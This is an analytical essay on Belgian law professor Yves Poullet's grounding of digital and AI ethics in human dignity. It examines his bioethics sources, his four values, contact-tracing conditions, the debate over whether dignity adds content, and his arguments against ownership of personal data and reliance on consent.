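# Yves Poullet on human dignity as the foundation of digital and AI ethics

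## Who is Yves Poullet, and where do his ethical values come from?

Yves Poullet is a Belgian law professor who has worked on the law of computing since the 1970s and on its ethics for about two decades. He holds that both should start from human dignity, the unconditional worth of every human being, and from the human rights that give dignity legal force. Other approaches start from people's ownership of their data, their consent, or technical tools that let them decide what to disclose. Poullet rejects ownership and thinks consent and technical tools do not protect people enough. He took his values from the international ethics of medicine, which is an unusual source for a technology lawyer and supports his position less directly than he suggests.

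### From Namur to UNESCO

Poullet founded the Centre de Recherche Informatique et Droit at Namur in 1979, when hardly any research centre studied the law of computing. The faculties of law and economics set it up with the institute of computer science. Degrave, De Terwangne and colleagues (2018) recall in *Yves Poullet, un homme à multiples facettes* that its first public event was a conference that September on data banks, companies and privacy. Poullet directed the centre until 2010. Shortly before he left, it merged with two groups working on technology assessment and on communication, so its lawyers began working alongside sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers. He then served as rector of the university until 2017.

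He has also been a regulator, sitting for twelve years on the Belgian privacy commission. A one-page CV, the Council of Europe's *Yves Poullet*, dates his membership of the litigation chamber of the Belgian Data Protection Authority to 2018. In *Why we need Info-Ethics*, a lecture to an online conference in Hyderabad, Poullet (2020) introduced himself as a lawyer living close to Brussels, which he said explained his point of view "but also its limits".

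He gave that lecture as chairman of a UNESCO group. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, uses the word "info-ethics" for the ethics of information and communication technology. Pohle (2014), in *UNESCO and INFOethics*, traces this work to a series of conferences between 1997 and 2000, where experts discussed online privacy and the commercial use of people's data. In the same period UNESCO created its Information for All Programme (IFAP), an intergovernmental programme on access to information and its use. Pohle (2016), in *Information for All*, treats the founding of IFAP as one of three processes through which UNESCO developed a policy on the information society. One of IFAP's six working groups deals with information ethics. It is inspired by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to UNESCO's *Information Ethics Working Group (IEWG)*, and its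 members come from countries including Jamaica, China, Morocco and Qatar. Poullet took charge of the group in 2020, as vice-chairman of IFAP, and it later contributed to UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the ethics of AI.

Poullet was writing about ethics before that appointment. *Rapport général introductif* (Poullet and Rouvroy, 2007) introduced a UNESCO regional conference hosted by the Council of Europe, the intergovernmental organisation that drew up the European Convention on Human Rights. Antoinette Rouvroy was then a researcher at Poullet's centre. Poullet's *UNESCO, ethics and human rights in the information society* (2010) appeared in a journal of communication ethics.

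Poullet won the 2019 Prix Olivier Debouzy for *La vie privée à l'heure de la société du numérique* ("Privacy in the age of the digital society"), which Larcier published the same year (CiNii, *Collection du CRIDS*). He explained the book's origin to Dufour (2019) in *Il est important de mettre l'humain au cœur de la réflexion sur le numérique*. In 2000, the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights made data protection a right of its own, separate from privacy. Many authors then set privacy aside as a purely negative idea, the right to be left alone. Poullet considered the separation of the two rights poorly founded, false and dangerous.

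The publisher's summary of Poullet's *Ethique et droits de l'Homme dans notre société du numérique* (2020) presents autonomy, dignity and social justice, advanced by human rights, as a way for people to regain some control over technology. It also raises the worry that appeals to ethics may become an alibi. *Le RGPD face aux défis de l'intelligence artificielle* (2020) deals with AI and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law. *Vie privée, liberté d'expression et démocratie dans la société numérique* (2020) is easily confused with the 2019 book because of its title, but it is a collection that Poullet edited and contributed one chapter to.

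### Why bioethics?

In 2007, Poullet and Rouvroy observed that the internet brings together views of the world that physical borders used to keep apart. They worried that without some common values it would become a tower of Babel in which people met one another's speech with fear and hatred. They therefore looked for values that people across cultures already accepted, and found them in the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, which UNESCO adopted on 19 October 2005.

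They gave two main reasons for the choice. First, states had already agreed on the declaration, and the agreement deserved more respect, in their view, because the negotiators had worked from cases and changes in biomedicine rather than from dogma. Second, bioethics and information ethics both concern human identity and the position of individuals in the face of technology. In support, they added that biologists had treated information as central to living processes since the 1970s.

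Poullet and Rouvroy seem to have given much weight to whether principles were widely accepted. Environmental ethics, with its principles of precaution and shared risk, also appealed to them as a model for the internet, but they noted that those principles had not yet won the same consensus.

It is doubtful how far a consensus on medicine carries over to information, since a government can endorse dignity in the hospital and still resist what it would require of a surveillance programme. UNESCO's experience suggests that consensus on information is harder to reach. Pohle recounts that its recommendation on multilingualism and universal access to cyberspace took six years, until 2003, because some member states fiercely opposed it. In 2013 states again worried about security, innovation and economic growth, and a resolution on internet issues, including privacy and ethics, was significantly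 revised before UNESCO adopted it.

The shared subject is a better reason, but Poullet and Rouvroy saw that it too has a limit, because information technology has an "eminently collective" side. They therefore extended autonomy to communities, arguing that a cultural community should be able to shape and express its own identity, online and elsewhere.

### The four values

In 2007 the values came in three groups: dignity with autonomy, solidarity with social justice, and the pair that bioethicists call beneficence and non-maleficence. By 2020 Poullet had a list of four:

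- Human dignity is the unconditional worth of every human being, whom others must treat as an end.
- Autonomy is a person's capacity to form and pursue their own idea of a good life, as a member of a society.
- Social justice requires people to reduce inequalities of access and participation, and to keep technology from discriminating against groups.
- Doing good without harm requires those who design and use a technology to seek benefits for individuals and society and to avoid injuring either.

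The content changed a little along with the headings. The 2007 argument for solidarity was that people are unequally vulnerable, mostly for reasons they did nothing to deserve, such as the region of their birth or a disability, so the fortunate owe something to the unfortunate. In the 2020 lecture, Poullet says much less about luck and much more about biased algorithms. He also adds that search engines and social networks have become so vital that everyone should have access to them.

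Poullet deliberately keeps his list of values short. In *About some international documents relating to the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), he complains that AI ethics documents keep "discovering" new values and confuse values with the means of securing them. The Montreal Declaration, an academic initiative, lists ten, from well-being to prudence. Poullet treats transparency as a means of making autonomy or non-discrimination effective, not as a value. He places gender equality under social justice, and care for the environment under doing good without harm.

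This is a sensible way to shorten a list, and it works well for transparency. Privacy is a harder case because Poullet placed it under autonomy in 2021, whereas in 2007 he and Rouvroy had traced it to both dignity and autonomy. If the two values are distinct, it should matter which of them privacy serves.

### What Beauchamp and Childress did not propose

In the same 2021 article, Poullet writes that UNESCO's text rests on four universal values, and he credits all four to Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, the American philosophers who published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in the late 1970s. Their approach still dominates bioethics, and BioEdge's *What ethical principles do we need in the Covid-19 pandemic* describes their four principles as familiar from medical schools. However, those principles are respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice, and do not include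 dignity.

| Poullet and Rouvroy, 2007 | Poullet, 2020 and 2021 | Beauchamp and Childress |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity, grouped with autonomy | Dignity | No separate principle |
| Autonomy, grouped with dignity | Autonomy | Respect for autonomy |
| Solidarity and social justice | Social justice | Justice |
| Beneficence and non-maleficence | Doing good without harm | Beneficence; non-maleficence |

Both lists have four entries because Poullet merges two of the American principles into one and adds dignity at the top. In 2007 he and Rouvroy were more careful. They only referred readers to Beauchamp and Childress in a footnote, and took their own definition of dignity from Immanuel Kant. Another possible source is the 2005 declaration, which puts human dignity and human rights first among its principles. But the declaration has fifteen articles of principles, including separate ones on privacy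 and the environment, so Poullet himself reduced them to four.

The error would be minor if it concerned any other value, but Poullet bases everything else on dignity. A reader who follows Beauchamp and Childress could accept the rest of his list and leave dignity out. He can still cite the states that endorsed dignity in 2005, but he cannot use the standard theory of bioethics to support it, so he needs his own argument that autonomy, justice and the avoidance of harm leave something out.

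### A declaration, not a convention

Poullet also mislabels the text he borrows from. In both the 2020 lecture and the 2021 article he calls it UNESCO's "Convention on Bioethics", although he and Rouvroy correctly called it a declaration in 2007 and a footnote to the 2021 article gives the proper title. A convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, whereas a declaration records what states agree on without binding them. UNESCO did adopt a convention on 20 October 2005, the day after the bioethics declaration, but it concerned the diversity of cultural expressions. By the time Poullet and Rouvroy wrote, 75 states and the European Community had joined it.

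The difference matters for their first reason for turning to bioethics. What states agreed to in 2005 committed them to little. That is enough to find values that most cultures can recognise. It is weaker support for the worldwide UNESCO convention on info-ethics that Poullet proposed in 2020, with the bioethics text as its model, because accepting a declaration on medicine does not show that a state would sign a treaty on information.

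Lawyers count declarations, recommendations and codes of conduct as soft law, which guides behaviour but has no binding legal force. An ethical value, by contrast, is a standard by which people judge what is good or just, and Poullet insists that ethics is a form of questioning with no single answer. A legal right gives its holder a claim against somebody who has a corresponding duty, and a court can enforce it.

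An example from the 2007 report illustrates the distinction. Poullet and Rouvroy ask whether anyone would dare to sign a petition if a powerful search engine might one day show the signature to a prospective employer. The value of autonomy gives a reason to object, and a code of conduct might persuade the search company to hold back, but only a right gives the signatory a claim to take to court.

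Data protection law governs how organisations collect and use information about identifiable people, and it supplies rights of this practical kind. Poullet and Rouvroy describe it as a "means" that derives from the right to privacy and serves dignity and autonomy under particular technological conditions. This is also why Poullet is uneasy about the EU Charter, which gives data protection the same standing as the privacy right it was supposed to serve. Poullet and Rouvroy add that values are ineffective without rights, but that judges in turn need the values to interpret old rights when technology changes.

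Poullet has to look beyond bioethics for legal force. He argues in 2021 that the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter already contain dignity, autonomy and social justice, and that the courts in Strasbourg and Luxembourg can make states respect them. This gives the values a much firmer legal basis than the declaration does, but only in Europe, and he set out to find values for a global network. In 2007, he and Rouvroy had proposed that states outside Europe join Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, as some had already joined its cybercrime treaty. That could extend the protection of autonomy well beyond Europe. It would do less for social justice because data protection law, as Poullet himself came to stress, deals much better with risks to individuals than with risks to groups and whole societies.

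## What does he mean by human dignity, and what does it rule out?

In 2007, Poullet and Rouvroy defined dignity as recognising every living human being as an end and never as a means, however much or little autonomy that person actually has. Their definition differs from what Kant wrote in two ways, and both affect what dignity can rule out.

### Kant's formula

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says that people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always also as an end and never merely as a means. Poullet and Rouvroy leave out "merely". Poullet leaves it out again in the Hyderabad lecture thirteen years later, where he attributes to Kant the rule that one must never consider an individual "as a tool but always as a target" ("target" presumably means "end").

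The omission makes the rule far too strict. A passenger uses a bus driver as a means of getting to work, which Kant allows as long as the passenger also respects the driver as someone with purposes of their own. Taken literally, Poullet's version would forbid the bus ride. It would also forbid contact tracing in an epidemic, which uses an infected person's data to warn strangers. Poullet accepts contact tracing, so he presumably means what Kant said.

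But once "merely" is restored, someone who objects to a database on grounds of dignity must show that its owner treats people only as something to use, not just that the owner uses them. The 2007 definition offers no test for this.

Poullet and Rouvroy also differ from Kant on who has dignity. Kant held that human dignity is grounded in autonomy, a rational being's capacity to give itself the moral law. Philosophers still argue about how far this covers infants or people with severe brain damage. Poullet and Rouvroy make dignity independent of autonomy, which protects more people but gives up Kant's reason for protecting anyone. They come closest to giving another reason in a footnote, where they quote the claim that human beings hold a special position because they are capable of rational action and of a good life with others. A patient in a permanent coma is capable of neither, so the claim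 supports that patient's dignity only if dignity comes from being human rather than from the individual's own capacities, an assumption Poullet and Rouvroy do not argue for.

### Why dignity is more than autonomy

Their argument for separating dignity from autonomy is easier to follow. Autonomy is a capacity that people have to different degrees. In another footnote, Poullet and Rouvroy quote the observation that human weakness, dependence and lack of information always limit autonomy, and that minors, coma patients and mentally ill people do not have it at all. If people owed respect only to one another's choices, they would owe these people nothing. The list is too broad, since most teenagers and most people with a mental illness make many of their own choices, but the example of coma patients is enough to support the argument.

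Little of this is original. In *The Barcelona Declaration*, Kemp and Rendtorff (2008) repeat definitions they had published in 2000, at the end of a European research project with 22 partners. Those definitions include the statement that dignity "should not be reduced to autonomy" and much of the passage that Poullet and Rouvroy quote. The project proposed four principles for bioethics: autonomy, dignity, integrity and vulnerability. The declaration supports Poullet's position better than Beauchamp and Childress do, because it treats dignity as a separate principle. However, it records agreement among European experts, so it cannot show the worldwide consensus he was looking for.

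### Vulnerability and solidarity

Vulnerability later became a theme of Poullet's own work. He lectured on it in Namur in January 2019 and published a short version and a long one. In the short version, Poullet (2020), in *Numérique, droit et vulnérabilités*, adopts a definition by Belgian sociologists, who describe vulnerability as an experience that reduces people's capacity to act and to take a full part in society. It takes three forms:

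- Intrinsic vulnerability comes from a person's own constitution, as with children, old people and people with disabilities.
- Relational vulnerability comes from a person's economic or social position, as with the poor, consumers and foreigners.
- Ontological vulnerability belongs to every human being, because all humans are fragile and suffer.

Poullet argues that the law has widened its protection in roughly this order. The Civil Code of 1804 gave guardians to children and to adults it considered incapable. Twentieth-century laws protected groups such as consumers, and in 2011 Belgium made it an offence to abuse another person's position of weakness. He thinks digital technology makes it necessary to protect everyone, because surveillance and profiling expose the whole population.

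This fits awkwardly with Poullet and Rouvroy's 2007 argument, which based solidarity on unequal vulnerability and dismissed shared vulnerability as a theoretical idea blind to actual inequalities. The two positions are compatible if everyone's exposure is a reason for rules that protect everyone, such as data protection law, and unequal exposure is a reason to give some people more help. Poullet does not put it this way, but he needs something like it. Dignity is equal for all, so it cannot by itself explain why a blind person should get more help than a sighted one in using a website.

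In the long version, *Le droit de la vulnérabilité au risque du numérique*, Poullet (2022) argues that dignity also gives everyone a right to whatever their society considers necessary for a dignified life, and that the state's duty to provide it can justify positive discrimination. He connects this with the economist Amartya Sen's idea of capabilities, the real opportunities people have to act and to develop. This adds a duty on the state to the 2007 sense of dignity, which limited what people may do to one another. Elsewhere, Poullet puts many of the things the state must provide under social justice.

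### What dignity forbids

Poullet's most frequent complaint is that organisations reduce people to their data. He makes it in the Hyderabad lecture and states it most precisely in a chapter on medicine that he wrote alone (Poullet 2023, in *IA et santé*, "AI and health"). There he argues that decisions about patients are contrary to dignity when they rest on such a reduction and the responsible professional can hardly dispute them, because dignity entitles a person to demand an explanation, to contest the decision and to be heard by a human being who can change it.

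This is the test that the 2007 definition lacked. On this view, an organisation may use people's data as a means so long as those people can still contest what it does. A hospital system that ranks patients by risk would pass if a patient could get a doctor to reconsider the ranking, and fail if the doctor merely approved whatever the system produced. Poullet considers the second outcome a real danger because he expects doctors to find it more and more risky to go against an algorithm. A patient in a coma cannot contest anything, so someone else must do it for them, but Poullet's wording does not provide for that.

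He also objects to manipulation through profiles. His 2020 chapter on vulnerability describes systems that steer drivers, judges and readers by offering a recommendation so convenient that they only have to click. It is less clear that such manipulation is a matter of dignity. He put it under dignity in the Hyderabad lecture, but in 2007 he and Rouvroy had discussed it under solidarity and social justice. The most natural complaint is that manipulation interferes with people's own choices, which would make it a matter of autonomy.

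Implants are a more extreme case. Poullet and Rouvroy wrote in 2007 that using radio chips to manipulate a person's brain from a distance could be incompatible with dignity, and in 2023 Poullet extended the concern to chips that might read or influence thoughts. He does not object to implants as such, and welcomes cochlear implants and a stimulator that detects an approaching epileptic seizure and sends signals to the brain to prevent it. Since the stimulator also acts on the brain without the patient's approval each time, his objection must be to control by someone else for purposes the patient does not share.

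In the Hyderabad lecture, he also includes under dignity the claims that robots are not persons and that humans are always liable for what robots do. These claims do not follow from his definition. Giving robots legal personality might be a bad idea, but it would treat human beings as a means only if companies used it to escape responsibility.

Poullet's main concern about human enhancement is justice rather than dignity. He worries that only the rich could afford implants that boost memory or treatments against ageing, and suggests that social security might pay for some innovations. He invokes dignity when he discusses gene editing, defining it as respect for each person as having equal worth, and infers that people must respect one another's "identity". He does not conclude that dignity forbids enhancement, but calls for public discussion and precaution. He also cites two French ethics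 committees that want to keep the ban on heritable changes to the human genome until the risks are clearer and society has debated them.

Identity is a fairly weak basis for a prohibition. Poullet reports that the National Autistic Society objected to a plan by Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, to treat autism, arguing that autism is part of who autistic people are. An autistic person who wanted the treatment could reply that their identity is theirs to change.

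### Contact tracing in 2020

Poullet devoted the last part of the Hyderabad lecture to the technologies that governments were using against Covid-19. Contact-tracing apps record which phones have been near one another, so that the app can warn people who have been close to someone infected. He set a number of conditions for them:

| What Poullet requires | Value |
|---|---|
| The app brings enough benefit compared with the alternatives, including those without technology | Doing good without harm (he does not name the value here) |
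| People choose whether to use it and can disconnect at any time | Autonomy |
| It records proximity by Bluetooth, not location by GPS | Autonomy |
| It erases data automatically after two weeks, and users' phones lose the app when the epidemic ends | Autonomy |
| The technology is accessible to all, starting with the most disadvantaged | Social justice |
| It does not stigmatise groups or neighbourhoods | Social justice |
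| No constant surveillance and no public marking of the sick | Dignity |

Most of the practical detail comes from autonomy. The preference for Bluetooth, for example, rests on the principle that a system should collect only the data it needs. Contact tracing has to establish who was near whom, but does not need their location. In his single sentence on dignity, Poullet rules out constant surveillance and the public targeting of people with the disease, and gives China's coloured QR codes as his example. Dignity sets a limit that no public-health benefit can justify crossing, but it would not help anyone choose between two apps that both respect it.

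His Indian example concerns justice. He reports that the government's app, Aarogya Setu, had more than 114 million registered users, less than 9% of the population. The government had softened its demands on private employers but still required the app in certain workplaces. By his account, that requirement alone covered more people than live in France and Singapore combined. Workers who lacked the money or education to use the app could lose their jobs. Access was also a problem in Belgium, where he says more than 11% of people had no mobile phone.

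Poullet rightly calls the Indian rule a risk of discrimination. It is just as plainly a breach of autonomy, since he says a few paragraphs earlier that such an app "might never be mandatory". Aarogya Setu also fails his Bluetooth requirement, because a report he quotes in a footnote describes it as using GPS as well, but he does not draw that conclusion.

Poullet is wrong about Canada. He cites COVI, an app from a consortium led by the Montreal AI institute Mila, to show how a government can decide whether an app is worthwhile. He says public discussion there led to the view that COVI would bring enough benefit to justify government adoption even if only 10% of the population used it. But the Canadian government never adopted COVI. On 31 July 2020, almost four weeks before the lecture, it launched a different app, COVID Alert. COVI's designers had planned to assess each user's risk of infection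 and give the authorities aggregated information, whereas COVID Alert only notified people of possible exposure, using the Bluetooth system built by Apple and Google. Canada is therefore not an example of a government accepting low take-up after a public debate. The mistake doesn't affect Poullet's conditions, and Canada's actual choice fits his preference for collecting little data better than COVI would have.

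### Does dignity add anything?

In 2003 the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in the *British Medical Journal* that medical ethics could drop the concept of dignity "without any loss of content". An essay in *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, a collection commissioned by the US President's Council on Bioethics, sets out her reasons. In her view, people use the word at worst as a slogan in place of an argument, and otherwise to restate a more precise idea. She thinks those who appeal to dignity at the end of life, for instance, want patients to decide about life-sustaining treatment, which is a matter of autonomy. Elsewhere, she argues, the word stands in for respect for persons, confidentiality, or bans on discrimination and abuse.

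Much of this applies to Poullet. He uses "dignity" to mean not being treated as a mere means, having the necessities of life, equal worth and respect for identity. Someone who followed Macklin could instead treat manipulation as a matter of autonomy, the necessities of life as justice, and the coloured QR codes as confidentiality.

The first replies to Macklin were not very strong. According to *Defending dignity* (2003), they unanimously rejected her claim and insisted that dignity is somehow foundational to medicine. But a value can be foundational without guiding a doctor's decisions. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated*, a review of the debate fifteen years later, concludes that some critics attacked claims Macklin had not made, while others argued forcefully that dignity has functions beyond respect for persons and their autonomy.

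Macklin can protect even Poullet's coma patient without mentioning dignity, because American bioethicists usually take "respect for persons" to include protecting people whose autonomy is diminished. The Belmont Report, the official American statement of research ethics from 1979, defines it this way. A defender of dignity can still ask why anyone owes the patient this protection, and the equal worth of every human being is a reasonable answer. But dignity then explains a rule that both sides already accept and does not add a new one.

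Cases in which people consent are more promising for the defenders. Kemp and Rendtorff hold that concern for dignity "precedes self-determination", and that society should stop desperate people from having to sell their organs or offer themselves for dubious experiments. A believer in autonomy can agree by arguing that desperate people do not choose freely. But autonomy allows a well-informed person in no particular need to sell a kidney. If dignity forbids this sale, the two concepts differ, and removing dignity would lose some content after all.

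Poullet has material for the same reply but does not always use it. The 2007 report mentions the Baja Beach Club, a nightclub business in the Netherlands and Spain, where half of the regulars had reportedly agreed to have a radio chip implanted so they could enter faster and pay for drinks. The customers chose freely and liked the result, so this would have been a good place to explain what dignity adds to autonomy. Poullet and Rouvroy use the story only to illustrate how attractive security and convenience are.

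When Poullet later rules out constant surveillance in an epidemic, he makes no exception for people who agree to it. And since dignity is inalienable under the 2007 definition, a patient who signed away human review of an algorithm's decision should still be able to demand it. On this reading, dignity sets limits that consent cannot lift, which is the best answer to Macklin that his texts support. But this reading also makes the concept's vagueness a more serious problem, because Poullet would be relying on a vague concept to overrule the choices of competent adults.

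## Why does he reject ownership of personal data as the basis of privacy?

Poullet rejects ownership of personal data as the basis of privacy because he thinks one person's privacy also matters to everyone else. He and Rouvroy made this argument in 2007, starting from the purpose of privacy. If dignity sets limits that consent cannot remove, the law will sometimes overrule people who have agreed to something. Ownership would avoid this by letting people sell, lend or withhold their data as they please.

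### Privacy as a condition of other freedoms

They describe the right to privacy as whatever protections people need to develop their personality in a given society and to maintain its democracy. Following the lawyer Herbert Burkert, they call the right fundamental because people need it to exercise their other freedoms. They also call it relative because it often conflicts with other people's rights, and judges have to settle its limits case by case.

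Poullet (2009), in *La loi des données à caractère personnel*, goes further and calls privacy "the" fundamental freedom. He explains this by comparing the internet with a traditional village. Villagers know a lot about one another, but they can shut their front doors. They can also guess who will gossip about a new car or a lost job, and behave accordingly. Internet users have much less of either protection, because their devices send out data about them from inside the home and they rarely know who is building a profile of them.

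For Poullet, privacy therefore means being able both to withdraw from other people and to take part in society with some control over what others know. People need to withdraw to form their own views, and they need that control to express them safely. This is convincing, but it does not make privacy "the" fundamental freedom, because privacy also depends on other freedoms. For example, people often learn about secret surveillance only because journalists are free to report it.

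### What the state must do

The European Court of Human Rights has long held that states must refrain from violating a right and also create the conditions in which people can exercise it. The second duty, known as a positive obligation, extends to relations between private parties. Poullet and Rouvroy see data protection laws as the way states meet this obligation now that organisations process so much personal information by computer.

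In *Quelques réflexions d'avant-propos*, Poullet (2019) reviews a book on human rights online and comes across cases including *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), which shows how far the duty goes. Someone had posted a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a twelve-year-old boy, and Finnish law did not let the police make the internet provider identify the culprit. The court found that Finland had violated the boy's privacy, although no official had intruded on it. To protect him, the state would have had to obtain another person's data against that person's will, which absolute ownership of data would have prevented.

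In the same text, Poullet defends his view that data protection is only a means to privacy. One contributor to the book had tried to distinguish the two rights in cases about employee surveillance, and Poullet replied that the reasoning and the results were the same under both. If he is right, control over data is valuable only because of what it does for people, and a law that protects data as their property is misdirected.

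### The census judgment

Poullet takes most of his material on this point from the German Constitutional Court. West Germany's parliament had unanimously passed a national census law, and on 15 December 1983 the court struck down parts of it. The court left the questionnaire largely intact but objected to rules that let officials pass the answers to other authorities. It also recognised a right to informational self-determination, a person's ability to know and influence what information others hold about them and what they do with it.

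The judges reasoned that uncertainty about being watched changes how people behave. Someone who does not know whether officials record unusual behaviour "will try not to attract attention", and someone who expects officials to record who attends a political meeting may stay at home. The judges concluded that this damages the common good as well as the individual, because a democracy depends on citizens who can act and cooperate.

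Poullet (2020), in *Numérique et droit*, calls this effect "anticipatory conformism". He compares it to Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the accused man does not know the charge and tries to behave as he thinks his judges expect. His 2019 book develops this comparison and the better-known one to Orwell's Big Brother. Poullet offers little evidence for what is a prediction about behaviour. In 2009 he mentioned psychologists who had found that people suppress spontaneous joy and anger when they believe someone is watching, but he named no study.

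Poullet and Rouvroy argue against ownership using a passage from the same judgment. The judges denied that anyone has "absolute, unlimitable mastery" over "his" data, because even personal information is "a reflection of social reality" and does not concern one individual alone. A loan record, for example, is about the lender as well as the borrower.

Poullet and Rouvroy quote this in a footnote to the sentence where they reject ownership. The only reason they give in that sentence is that self-determination is a condition of taking part in a democratic society. In another footnote they add that self-determination is, strictly speaking, a capacity that the law should respect and encourage.

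The quotation does not fully support their argument. The judges were explaining why citizens must accept some limits on their control over data when an overriding public interest, such as a census, requires it. The judges were not considering whether people may sell their data. Ownership is also rarely absolute. People own their houses even though they must obey planning rules and may have to give them up for a new road. The judgment excludes unlimited ownership of data but leaves limited ownership possible.

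The judges' point about conformity is a better argument. If democracy suffers when citizens become cautious, people who sell their data may harm others who had no part in the sale, and the price will not reflect that harm.

### Why consent is not enough

Poullet and Rouvroy accept that consent can be necessary for using someone's data, but deny that it is ever sufficient. Consent is not always necessary, since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as Poullet explained in 2020, also lets an organisation use data on other grounds, including a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own.

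Their first reason for calling consent insufficient is poverty. They use Amartya Sen's idea of capabilities to argue that a formal freedom to sell means different things to different people. A small payment that a rich person would ignore may be hard for a poor person to refuse. Other kinds of dependence have the same effect. Poullet noted in 2019 that European data protection authorities do not accept an employee's consent as a justification for monitoring at work. In 2020 he gave the example of internet users who are forced to accept cookies.

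Second, one person's disclosure puts pressure on others. Suppose a life insurer offers a discount to customers who share the results of a genetic test. Those with good results will share them, and the insurer will suspect everyone who does not. Soon people with average results have to share theirs too. Each of them consents, but other customers' disclosures have made refusing expensive.

Poullet and Rouvroy call this a "domino" effect and cite the American legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin, but the domino theory in the passage they quote holds that once some people put a price on a thing, they and others gradually lose the ability to value it in any other way. That theory concerns how people think about goods, whereas the insurance example works even if everybody still regards their genes as priceless. Radin's text would have better supported an argument against ownership itself, since a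 market in personal data might lead people to see their secrets as merchandise.

They take a third consideration from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose idea of contextual integrity is that people share information in a particular setting and reasonably expect it to be used according to that setting's norms. A patient who tells a doctor about their depression does not expect their employer to hear about it. This is a good objection to unlimited reuse but a weaker one to ownership, because an owner could sell data for one purpose and forbid all others.

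Some uses of data may be wrong even when they are accurate and profitable. Poullet and Rouvroy ask whether an insurer may charge a woman more for life insurance because she lives with a violent partner. Asking for her consent would not help much, since she needs the policy. They suggest requiring companies to disclose their criteria and allowing those affected to negotiate over them collectively, with a public authority to arbitrate if necessary.

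### The case for ownership

Defenders of ownership have answers to some of these objections. Kenneth Laudon, an American professor of information systems, argued in *Markets and Privacy* (1996) that organisations invade privacy so often because personal information costs them too little. He proposed a national market in which people would deposit their information in accounts and companies would pay to use it. He expected companies to use less information if the price were higher.

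Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, in *Radical Markets* (2018), base their argument on labour rather than property. They want companies to treat data as the product of work, because people supply data that help train AI systems and hardly anyone is paid for it. Because a single user has no bargaining power, they propose unions of data workers.

The French think tank GenerationLibre made the most direct case for treating personal data as property in its 2018 report *Mes data sont à moi* ("My data are mine"). It wanted people to be able to sell their data, or to keep them and pay for online services with money.

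The argument from poverty works best against GenerationLibre's proposal, under which privacy would cost money and the poor would have less of it. It is weaker against Posner and Weyl, because poor people already give their data away and a wage would at least leave them better off. None of Poullet's reasons answers the complaint that companies make large profits from data they get for free.

All three proposals would increase the pressure that one person's disclosure puts on others, because they would pay people to disclose. Poullet could also have used his 2009 description of profiling as a technique that applies to one person what a company has learned from data about other people. In his example, the contents of a shopping basket and the time of day indicate with 89% certainty that a customer is single, likes distant travel and might commit fraud. Customers who had never sold any data would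 still be exposed to such profiling if enough other people had sold theirs.

Treating personal data as property could also make it harder for people to change their minds later. Rouvroy (2008), in *Réinventer l'art d'oublier et de se faire oublier*, argues that people are autonomous only if they can change direction instead of repeating what their old traces predict. The GDPR gives this freedom some protection by letting people withdraw their consent at any time, but an ordinary sale gives the seller no such right. Buyers would pay little for data they might have to return at any moment, so a market of the kind Laudon had in mind would probably require people to give up the right to withdraw.

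### Bargaining alone

In *Du fétichisme de la donnée personnelle*, published in a volume in Poullet's honour, the Namur sociologist Claire Lobet-Maris (2018) criticises the fixation on personal data, though she does not discuss Poullet. She takes the word "fetishism" from Marx, who used it to mean treating relations between people as if they were properties of things. She compares the internet with the factory. From the late nineteenth century, managers turned workers' know-how into formal methods and later into software. Workers resisted, and won collective agreements and pay scales in return. Websites now do something similar with people's identities, but they meet little resistance because they offer attention from others and help with sorting through too much information.

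In her view, users also cannot resist together. Profiling sorts them into constantly changing statistical groups that they cannot see, so they do not discover what they have in common. Under the law, each of them is then asked to consent separately. The law treats privacy as essential to democracy but leaves individuals to defend it alone, a problem she calls the "privacy bug", a term she takes from the American lawyer Julie Cohen. She adds that people consent to handing over a piece of data, when what matters is the many ways companies profit from it afterwards.

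This weakens the case for ownership more than it weakens Poullet's, since ownership would multiply the individual bargains. It is also a problem for the unions that Posner and Weyl propose. Like her, Posner and Weyl make the comparison with labour, but a union needs members who know they have interests in common.

The criticism also applies to data protection law, which relies heavily on individuals to read notices and exercise their rights. The collective negotiation that Poullet and Rouvroy suggested in 2007 would partly address this problem. In 2020, Poullet again wrote that companies owe transparency to people as a group, and mentioned associations that could contest an algorithm's results on their behalf. Such associations would help people in a dispute, but would give them less influence than negotiating the criteria beforehand.

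The judges in the census case expected people to hide when they felt watched, but Lobet-Maris observes that many people who worry about being tracked also display their lives online. In her surveys, people reacted to the loss of privacy by withdrawing or resigning themselves to it. Resignation may harm democracy as much as conformity does, but it is a different reaction, and telling people more about who holds their data may do little to overcome it.

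### Software and design

In the 1990s, many people hoped that software would make consent work. The best-known attempt was the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. A website published its privacy policy in a form that computers could read, the user recorded their preferences once, and the browser warned the user if the two conflicted.

Poullet and Rouvroy thought such tools created an illusion of control. P3P could alert users to a site's bad terms, but it could not get them better ones and did not check whether the site kept its promises. Even a perfect version would not have changed poverty or social pressure. The consortium declared the standard obsolete in 2018.

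They also had a more general point about technology, which they took from the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig. The design of a system regulates people's behaviour much as a law does, because it makes some actions easy and others impossible. An electronic signature that people use everywhere may be very secure, for example, and still let others link everything they sign. Users have no say in such a choice when they accept or refuse a service, so Poullet and Rouvroy wanted society to intervene earlier, in three ways:

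- Value-sensitive design builds ethical requirements into a technology from the start of its development. They wanted the people affected to deliberate democratically about those requirements, including in the private bodies that set technical standards.
- The precautionary principle requires an assessment of a technology's risks to society, health and the environment while engineers are still developing it, and lets public authorities step in.
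- New rights would protect a "virtual home" as the law protects a physical one, and would let people understand and control their devices, disconnect, and communicate under a pseudonym.

The second proposal conflicts with their observation, earlier in the same text, that nobody can predict how people will use a new information technology. Cookies began as a way for a website to keep track of a visitor during one session, and radio tags as a replacement for bar codes. Both became tools for following people. Both would probably have passed an assessment at the design stage, so precaution would only work if someone repeated the assessment as the uses changed.

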